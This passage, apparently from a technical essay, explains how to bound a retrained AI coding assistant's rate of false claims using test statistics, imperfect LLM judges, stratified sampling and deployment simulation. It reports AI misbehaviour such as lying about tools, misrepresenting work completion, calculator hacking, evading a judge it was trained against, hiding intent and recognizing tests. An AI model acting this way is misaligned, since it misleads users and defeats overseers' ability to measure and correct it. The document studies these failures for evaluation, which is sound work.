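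If $r_0$ is 1 in 1,000 and $r_1$ is 1 in 10,000, each clean session raises $L$ by about 0.09%. A test with only clean sessions therefore ends after 3,327 sessions, about 11% more than the fixed test needs. A false claim divides $L$ by ten, and it takes about 2,557 more clean sessions to recover. The same budget applies across versions. If it is split into five attempts at 1% each, $L$ restarts at 1 after every retraining and has to reach 100, which takes 5,115 clean sessions.

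Even careless retrying does less damage than training against the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the example of a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and a detector that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the detector to the training objective, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training can teach a misaligned model to pass.

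The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A commenter on the post objects that they probably are not, because either many methods work or almost none do. Earlier failures are then evidence about whether the version that finally passes is fixed. For the coding assistant, suppose each retraining either removes the false claims completely or leaves them at 1 in 1,000, and the developer initially considers every success rate for retraining equally likely. A version that passes the 1,000-session test on the first attempt has a 73% chance of being completely fixed. A version that passes on the fifth attempt, after four failures, has only a 35% chance, even though its own test result is the same.

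### What the developer believed beforehand

These percentages come from a Bayesian calculation. It starts with a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the misbehavior rate before the test. Weighting each possible rate by the probability of the test results at that rate gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. If the misbehavior appears in none of $n$ sessions, a rate $r$ gets the weight $(1-r)^n$.

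A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ clean sessions. This is nearly the same as the bound from the zero-failure formula. Littlewood and Wright show that the numbers of clean test runs the two approaches need for the same bound differ by exactly one. The Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives a bound of about $1.9/n$. A model with exactly that rate would produce a clean test about 15% of the time, so the lower bound comes from the prior rather than stronger data.

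Neither prior resembles what a developer actually believes about a repaired model. Both give even odds that the assistant now makes false claims in more than half of its sessions, when the old version made them in 2%. A developer may think it more plausible that the retraining either worked completely or left some particular rate behind. With even odds between a complete fix and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of the latter after 3,000 clean sessions is

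$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.999^{3000}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.999^{3000}} \approx 0.047.$$

The table compares the four priors after the same test of 3,000 clean sessions.

| Prior | 95% upper bound | Expected false claims per million sessions | Chance that the next 3,000 sessions are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 333 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | about 1 in 1,560 | 167 | 71% |
| Even odds: complete fix or 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 47 | 95% |
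| Even odds: complete fix or 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 43 | 89% |

The bound of zero is arithmetically correct, since the developer now assigns more than 95% probability to a complete fix. But it is very sensitive to the starting probabilities. If the developer had started with a 52% probability of the 1-in-1,000 rate instead of 50%, the bound would be 1 in 1,000.

The posterior also depends on how bad an incomplete fix would be.

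| Rate if the fix is incomplete | Posterior chance of an incomplete fix, from a prior of 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 43% | 87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 49% | 90% |

The test provides little evidence about whether failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000 remain, so a developer who reports high confidence that none do had nearly all of that confidence before the first session ran.

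The rate can't be exactly zero, so "complete fix" here means a rate low enough that no user will ever see a failure. This definition is sufficient for the calculation.

One way to rely less on the prior is to state only beliefs that someone can defend and calculate the worst result consistent with them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, call this conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the developer can defend a 50% chance of a complete fix but has no idea what the rate would be if the fix is incomplete. After 3,000 clean sessions, the least favorable possibility is a rate of about 1 in 2,350, which is high enough to matter but would still produce a clean test fairly often. The expected number of false claims is at most 93 per million sessions. If the developer can defend only a 10% chance of a complete fix,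 this limit rises to 367, slightly worse than the result under the uniform prior.

### Credit for earlier versions

Engineers faced the same questions decades ago with software for nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Wright used the example of a reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when its sensors detect danger. The requirement was 99% confidence that the system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Under a uniform prior, meeting it takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the system failed during the test, the engineers would have to repair the fault before testing again. The regulator proposed treating the repaired system as new and repeating the same test.

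Littlewood and Wright show that this is too lenient after an early failure. Their rule counts the demands made before the repair and requires 6,635 in total when one of them failed. The repaired version therefore needs 6,634 more clean demands if the failure came on the first demand, 5,635 if it came on demand 1,000, and only 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the test, because by then the system had gone a long time without failing. Under the same rule at 95% confidence, a coding assistant that made a false claim in session 500 would need about 4,240 clean sessions after retraining, compared with about 3,000 for a version with no history.

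They prefer a stricter requirement based on the chance that future demands will all succeed. For example, an operator might require an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands. This also takes 4,602 clean demands at first, but after any failure the next test is longer than the original. If the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the repaired system needs another 5,079 clean demands.

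The rule gives the repair no credit because nobody knows how much of the unreliability came from the repaired fault. That is cautious if the fix helped or had no effect, but too generous if it made things worse, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge, because clean runs from an earlier and possibly better version count toward the new one. The first rule also doesn't protect against repeated attempts. The calculation is the same as for extending a test after a failure, so at the 95% level a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing within two attempts.

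A developer might instead use the old version's record as the prior for the new one, assuming that retraining did not make the false claims more common. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. The change might have reduced the failure rate only if that rate was very high, and then only enough to bring it down to a mediocre rate. Clean tests quickly rule out a very high rate but can leave a mediocre one plausible. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 in 100,000, whereas using the old system's distribution directly would give about 0.9 in 100,000.

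Confidence that the new system is no worse can also be nearly useless by itself. In another example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system's rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected rate falls from 11% before testing to 0.104% after 1,000 clean tests, but further clean tests never bring it below 0.1%, because nothing in these beliefs implies a rate better than 1 in 1,000. For the coding assistant, whose old rate was 2%, "no worse than before" would leave the worst case at 2% however many sessions were clean. Nobody would believe the rate was still 2% after 3,000 clean sessions, so the developer's real prior must include some chance of a much larger improvement.

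Several assumptions of this work hold only partly for a retrained model. The reactor engineers had a simulator that produced realistic demands, and they could tell with confidence whether the system had handled each one correctly. An AI developer has to work to get realistic test inputs and reliable grading. The engineers also assumed that demands were independent, which is reasonable for fresh sessions but not for many rollouts of a few prompts. Salako and Zhao (2022) derive bounds that account for doubt about independence in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The biggest difference is in the repair. A programmer can often find the faulty line, change it and argue that the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining adjusts weights that many behaviors share, so it is harder to justify counting clean runs of the previous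 version as evidence about the new one. The safest way to compute a bound is to restart the count at zero after each retraining and set an error budget for the repeated attempts.

### How far testing alone can go

Successive fixes tend to bring diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose engineers repaired a fault after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, but the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Frequent faults are found and repaired first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and reduce the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Retraining probably has diminishing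 returns too, since the failures a developer can collect for training are mostly the common ones.

Extrapolating the trend means assuming improvement that no test has yet confirmed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. The trend line implied that reaching the reliability aircraft require would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing many copies in parallel would also take too long. Across 10,000 copies, a system that fails once in $10^{10}$ hours would take 114 years to show its first failure.

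A strong prior cannot easily make up for limited testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts out ignorant about a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give only even odds that it will last as long again. An assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours before the next failure, after only a thousand hours of testing, essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

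Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. Some AI products qualify. An internal coding assistant with 200 sessions a day handles 730,000 sessions in ten years, so about 2.2 million clean test runs would show that a failure happens less than once a decade. For an assistant with a million sessions a day, showing the same would take about 11 billion clean runs.

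Cheaper computing has made very large tests more practical since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that when the number of runs is no longer the limit, other doubts become the limit, including whether the test reliably distinguishes correct results from failures.

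## Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that the judge labels every rollout correctly. Real judges miss some failures and flag some good rollouts. Let $s$ now stand for the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and $f$ for its false-positive rate, the share of good rollouts that it flags. At a residual rate of $r$, the expected share of flagged rollouts is

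$$q = sr + f(1-r).$$

Suppose the retrained coding assistant still makes false claims in 1 session in 10,000, and the judge catches 80% of these sessions but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million sessions, 100 contain false claims. The judge flags 80 of these and about 1,000 of the others, so only about 7% of its flags are correct, and the raw flag rate is about eleven times the true rate.

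| True rate | Real flags per million sessions | False flags per million | Share of flags that are real | Flag rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 16,000 | 980 | 94% | 0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 101 |

This judge slightly understates the old rate of 2% and greatly overstates the new one. Retraining cut the true rate by a factor of 200, but the flag rate falls by a factor of only about 16. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same effect at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the platform's rules. Missing 20% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most 20%, while false flags can raise it to many times the true rate.

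False flags can be a serious problem even when the behavior is fairly common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. A single reviewer's checks and statistical correction reduced the estimate to 5.0%. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to decide whether generated medical texts gave a sensitive diagnosis. An annotator checked 300 texts and found that 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were false. In 15 of those 19, the judge had cited only symptoms. Manual review of all 1,084 symptom-only positives among the model's outputs then reversed 890.

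### Subtracting the false flags

If the developer knows $s$ and $f$, the equation for $q$ can be solved for the true rate. Rewriting it as $q = f + (s-f)r$, subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s-f$ gives

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat q - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the worked example, the correction gives $(0.00108-0.001)/0.799$, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

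The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in $f$ changes the estimate a lot. If the developer uses 0.0009 for $f$ instead of 0.001, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.25 in 10,000, and if they use 0.0011, it is negative.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. In the notation used here, with $n$ judged rollouts, $m_0$ hand-labelled good rollouts and $m_1$ hand-labelled failures, the variance is approximately

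$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-r)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + r^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

When failures are rare, the factor $r^2$ makes errors in $s$ almost irrelevant, but errors in $f$ count almost fully. Even with unlimited judged rollouts and a known $s$, the developer would need about 1.7 million hand-labelled good sessions to reach a relative standard error of 30%. Without a judge, the developer could get the same precision by hand-labelling about 111,000 random sessions.

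Lee and colleagues also derive when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of hand labels used directly. For rare failures, their condition is roughly

$$f < r\,s(2s-1).$$

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches 80% of bad sessions, it would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 20,000 good sessions. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, met the paper's condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

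Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in a hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) finds that PPI++ handles weak judges better because it gives their verdicts less weight. But in the worked example, the best adjustment would reduce the number of hand labels needed by only about 6%.

Testing whether the rate is below a tolerance runs into the same problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance into a maximum flag rate, then lower that maximum to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the worked example's judge gives a maximum of 1.8 flags per 1,000 sessions. If the developer estimated $f$ from 3,000 good sessions, the allowance for uncertainty would lower it to about 0.85. A perfect assistant would still get about one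 false flag per 1,000 sessions and would probably fail. The same 3,000 hand labels, used directly and all clean, would have established the bound without a judge. (The method is better suited to common failures. One of the paper's main illustrations uses a tolerance of 25%.)

Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, $f$ is over 90% of the measured rate. The correction is most necessary when this share is high, but it is also least precise then, so an analysis should include the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by resampling the hand-labelled data together with the test results.

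### Reading every flag and some of the rest

Hand labels are more useful if the developer spends them where failures are likely. In a two-stage review, people read every flagged rollout and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose the judge flags $A$ of $N$ rollouts and reviewers confirm $a$ of those flags. They also read $u$ unflagged rollouts and find $b$ failures. The estimated rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{a}{N} + \left(1-\frac{A}{N}\right)\frac{b}{u}.$$

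In the worked example, reviewers would read about 1,080 flagged sessions and confirm about 80 false claims. If they read 1,080 random sessions instead, they would have a 10% chance of finding at least one. The estimate no longer depends on $f$, because the reviewers discard the false flags.

Finding the missed failures is much harder. If reviewers find no failures in $u$ unflagged sessions, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate among such sessions is about $3/u$. After reviewers read 3,000 of them and find none, the judge could still have missed up to 1,000 false claims per million, far more than the 80 it caught. To show that the judge missed no more than it caught, reviewers would need to read about 37,500 unflagged sessions and find no failures. Bounding the misses at 1 in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 sessions, as many as a hand-labelled test without a judge.

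If the judge gives a suspicion score as well as a verdict, reviewers can read a larger share of the unflagged sessions with high scores, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores from other models this way to choose which content to label. The method saves work only if missed failures tend to have higher scores than good sessions.

Two-stage review also changes which judge is best. Pinterest mostly reports uncorrected labels, so Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts for few false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. A developer whose reviewers read every flag can accept more false positives. A judge with 95% sensitivity that wrongly flags 1 good session in 100 would miss 5 false claims per million sessions instead of 20, but reviewers would have to read about 10,000 flags.

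The result of checking the unflagged sample is easy to misreport. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to flag posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Annotators checked 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures. The paper calls 6/361, or 1.7%, the false negative rate, but this is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The false negative rate is the share of disclosures that the model missed, which can be much larger. In the worked example, the judge misses 20% of the false claims, even though only 0.002% of unflagged sessions contain one.

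Human reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 sessions would report about four failures in 37,500 unflagged sessions even if those sessions contained none. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure reported in the unflagged sessions. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a second stage of review tried to refute the first stage's findings and confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems.

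### How missed failures weaken a clean result

When the judge flags nothing, false positives are no longer a concern, but missed failures are. A session contains a failure that the judge catches with probability $sr$, so the zero-failure calculation bounds $sr$ instead of $r$. Dividing by $s$ gives

$$r \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}.$$

After 3,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is 1 in 1,000 if the judge is perfect, 1 in 800 if it detects 80% of misbehavior, and 1 in 200 if it detects 20%. With the 80% judge, the developer can bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000 with about 750 more clean sessions.

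The value of $s$ is itself an estimate. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures. To keep overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for $s$ and 2.5% for the clean test. The lower limit on $s$ is then about 66%, and the bound on the residual rate is about 1 in 540. Even a perfect record on a small sample leaves $s$ uncertain. The judge of medical texts caught all 32 real diagnoses in its check, which shows only that its sensitivity was above about 91%.

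Zero flags also put an upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate, because each good session was a chance for a false flag. In the 10,000-sample test by Angell and colleagues, the judge flagged no answers to 82.1% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B. If false flags were equally likely for every request, the judge's false-positive rate on this model must have been below about 2 in 100,000. But a judge can also have few false positives because it is too lenient.

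Some judges are very lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared several language-model judges with human labels. Three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged responses. For one, the ratio was about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, and adding examples to the prompt reduced it to about 5 to 1. ChatGPT made more false positives than misses. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing some responses, disproportionately the misaligned ones. Counting these refusals as clean verdicts would lower the judge's sensitivity further.

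The rest of the test system can miss failures that the judge notices. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language-model judge and an automatic gate that decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 125 because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's quality scores. With no evidence that the gate's sensitivity is above zero, $3/(ns)$ gives no useful bound, however many conversations pass. The developer should measure $s$ for the whole system by feeding it known failures and counting how many it flags.

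Zhang and colleagues also found that the gate was worst at catching defects that depend on several turns of the conversation, such as an order that no longer matches the customer's cart. The coding assistant's false claims are of this kind, because to check a claim like "All tests pass", the judge has to compare it with the commands the assistant ran earlier.

### Measuring sensitivity on the fixed model

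Failures are easiest to collect from the old version, but a judge that catches most of those may miss the ones that remain after the fix. Suppose 90% of the old assistant's false claims were blatant, because it ran no test command in the session, and 10% were subtle, because it ran one test file and reported that the whole suite had passed. If the judge catches 95% of the blatant claims and 30% of the subtle ones, its sensitivity on the old version is 88.5%.

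Retraining then removes all the blatant claims and none of the subtle ones. The residual rate is 1 in 500, and the judge's sensitivity is now 30%. The chance that 3,000 sessions produce no real flags is about 17%. If that happens, a developer who uses the old sensitivity would report a bound of 1 in 885, which is below the true rate. The correct sensitivity gives a bound of 1 in 300.

Lee and colleagues' correction can reuse old measurements of the judge if its error rates depend only on whether a rollout is really good or bad. Fiedler tested this with two models' answers to biology questions, measuring judge quality by $s-f$. For one judge, $s-f$ was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval that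 excluded zero. Two versions of one assistant are probably more alike than these two models, but the fix is meant to change the behavior that the judge has to recognize, so the judge's error rates could still change.

Ideally, the developer would measure the judge's sensitivity, $s$, on a random sample of the fixed model's own failures, but these may be too rare to collect. The developer can instead provoke failures with difficult tasks, or edit honest sessions so that the final report is subtly false. Both methods provide enough cases to test the judge, but those cases may not resemble the failures that occur in real use. It is therefore safer to report the bound for several values of $s$, including the sensitivity on the subtlest cases.

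### When the fix was trained against the judge

Sensitivity can fall much further if the developer used the same judge in training, for example by rewarding the assistant whenever the judge found no false claim. The old assistant made false claims in 2% of sessions. A judge might catch 80% of these because it reliably detects some kinds of false claim and never detects others. If training removes all the false claims the judge can detect and no others, 0.4% of sessions will still contain false claims, and the judge's sensitivity on the new version will be zero. In a test of 3,000 sessions, the judge would flag none of the roughly 12 with false claims, and running more sessions would not help.

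The result could be worse than this if the assistant also learns to make its false claims harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behavior often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide that intent.

A milder version of this problem occurs even if the judge never provides a reward. If the developer uses the judge to find failures for retraining, the training data contains only the kinds of failure that the judge can recognize. The fix may generalize to other kinds of failure, but a test with the same judge cannot show whether it did.

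The developer therefore needs a judge that played no part in training, preferably one with a different underlying model and different instructions. The two judges may still miss the same failures, so people should also read a random sample of sessions that neither judge flagged. At a residual rate of 1 in 250, reading about 750 sessions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

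## Drawing test inputs from real use

The bounds so far apply when the developer draws test sessions at random from the target distribution. In most safety tests, evaluators instead write prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or collect conversations that earlier models handled badly. These tests find failures efficiently, but the failure rate they measure depends on how the evaluators chose the prompts.

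One of OpenAI's standard tests consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on this kind of test do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues published both rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.4:

| Kind of failure | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 responses | Ratio of the two rates |
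|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Multiplying the first column of rates by a single factor would not give the second. The columns also rank the failures differently, since sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use but not on the difficult prompts. Finding no failures on difficult prompts does not guarantee a low rate in real use either. GPT-5.4 never assisted with non-violent wrongdoing on the difficult prompts, but it did so in about 1 in 8,800 real responses.

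### Oversampling the risky sessions

A developer can still concentrate on risky inputs and get a valid rate, provided that the developer knows how common those inputs are in real use. In stratified sampling, the developer divides real sessions into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by the groups' shares of real use. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real sessions, and the developer finds $k_h$ failures in $n_h$ sessions drawn at random from it, the estimated residual rate is

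$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose the test suite times out in 5% of the coding assistant's sessions. The retrained assistant makes false claims in 1 in 500 of those sessions and 1 in 100,000 of the others, or about 1.1 in 10,000 overall. Reaching a relative standard error of 30% takes about 101,000 sessions with simple random sampling and about 25,000 with the most efficient stratified design, 43% of them with timeouts. That design makes $n_h$, the number of sessions sampled from group $h$, proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$, where $W_h$ is the group's share of all sessions and $r_h$ is its failure rate. The developer has to guess $r_h$ in advance, perhaps from the old version's failures. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

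The saving depends on seeing some failures. If every session is clean, the failures that remain could all be in the group that the developer tested least, relative to its share of real use. The upper bound is then about

$$3 \times \max_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}.$$

If the developer splits 3,000 clean sessions equally between the two groups, the bound on the overall rate is about 1 in 530, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random sample of the same size. But the bound for sessions with timeouts is tighter, at 1 in 500. A random sample would include only about 150 such sessions and give a bound of 1 in 50.

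The weights have to come from real traffic, for example by sorting a random sample of sessions into groups. If timeouts occur in 10% of sessions and the developer gives them a weight of 5%, the estimate will be about half the true rate. Hand-written prompts usually can't be weighted, because nobody knows what share of real sessions each one represents.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues take their inputs directly from use of the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation. It has six steps:

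1. Choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, using an automated audit.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions that the judge will use for each one.
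5. Count how often each misbehavior occurs and use that rate as the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same frozen instructions to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The method measures failures per response, so estimating failures per session requires a conversion. A coding assistant that makes a false claim in 1 in 1,000 responses, independently each time, would make at least one in about 2% of sessions with 20 responses. The simulation also stops after one response, so it cannot show how a user would react or how the conversation would develop. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

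Their 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content such as harassment and misaligned actions such as lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, before release, then improved the simulation after release and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, after both sets of forecasts were registered.

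### How good the forecasts were

Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's difficult prompts on the nine categories that both covered. There, the simulation got 12 of 13 such changes right (92%) and the difficult prompts got 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where they produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

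The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that every rate stayed the same as under GPT-5.2.

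Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast better than this assumption of unchanged rates, but the test did not support that prediction (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Before the team corrected a transcription error in one of the old rates, the average had favored the simulation, though not significantly (p = 0.20).

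| Misbehavior, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For lying about tools, which had tripled, the simulation's forecast was much more accurate than assuming no change. For fabricated facts, it was less accurate by about as much, because it forecast a large fall and the rate rose. For misrepresenting work completion, the category closest to the coding assistant's false claims, the forecast was within 9% of the outcome, but assuming no change was still more accurate.

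The simulation scored better than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know the size of the change until after release, so can't use it to choose between the two forecasts. However, a fix gives the developer a reason to expect a large change in the misbehavior it targets, so the simulation seems the better choice there. For side effects on other behaviors, the old rate may be as good or better.

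The simulation did better in the comparison with difficult prompts. The team turned scores on those prompts into forecasts by fitting a separate trend for each category to data from earlier models. The simulation had the better score in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the fitted trends after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmatory.

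The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, but the real rate tripled. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-5.4 to remove this behavior, the simulation would have made the fix look successful.

### Where the errors came from

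A forecast can fail because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, after release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate on its own, and $r_{\text{real}}$ for its rate in production. Then

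$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the environment error, since both of its rates use the same model and the same source of prefixes. The second is the prefix error. The two errors can be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was software for sampling responses that differed from the production version, which it has since addressed. Prefixes also mattered less than when the team collected them might suggest, though there was room for improvement. Misbehavior rates in the median category varied more within one model's deployment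 than between adjacent deployments, so the most recent traffic may give better forecasts. (Changes to system prompts during deployment complicate this comparison.)

Before releasing anything, a developer can check the simulated environment by running the old version in it on that version's own traffic. The old coding assistant made false claims in 2% of real sessions. If it makes them much less often when the developer replays those sessions, the simulation is missing something that causes false claims, and a clean result from the new version deserves little trust.

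Coding agents are especially difficult to simulate because one session may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then received a real session and a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

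That test measures whether simulated sessions look real, which does not guarantee that they have the right failure rate. OpenAI checked the rates more directly by simulating GPT-5.4 on the model's own coding traffic. The simulated misbehavior rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

### New failures and the detection threshold

The coding assistant's developer is looking for a known misbehavior, but retraining can also introduce new ones. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to find it. They assumed that the audit always notices a kind that appears at least 10 times and that at most 10 new kinds exist. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, each gets 0.5%. The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ for which

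$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta) < 10] \le 0.005.$$

The threshold is about 0.003%, or 20 expected cases in the sample. The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kinds of misbehavior. At a million responses a day, a kind that occurred just below the threshold would still appear nearly 30 times a day.

The result also depends on the assumption that the audit detects anything that appears 10 times. The only evidence for this is a retrospective test in which the audit found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1 and relatively common. Subtler behaviors may be harder to detect (the previous section covers judges that miss failures).

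### Whether the model can recognize the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use, which would make the measured rate too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of transcripts from alignment evaluations. On this and the other measures, rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

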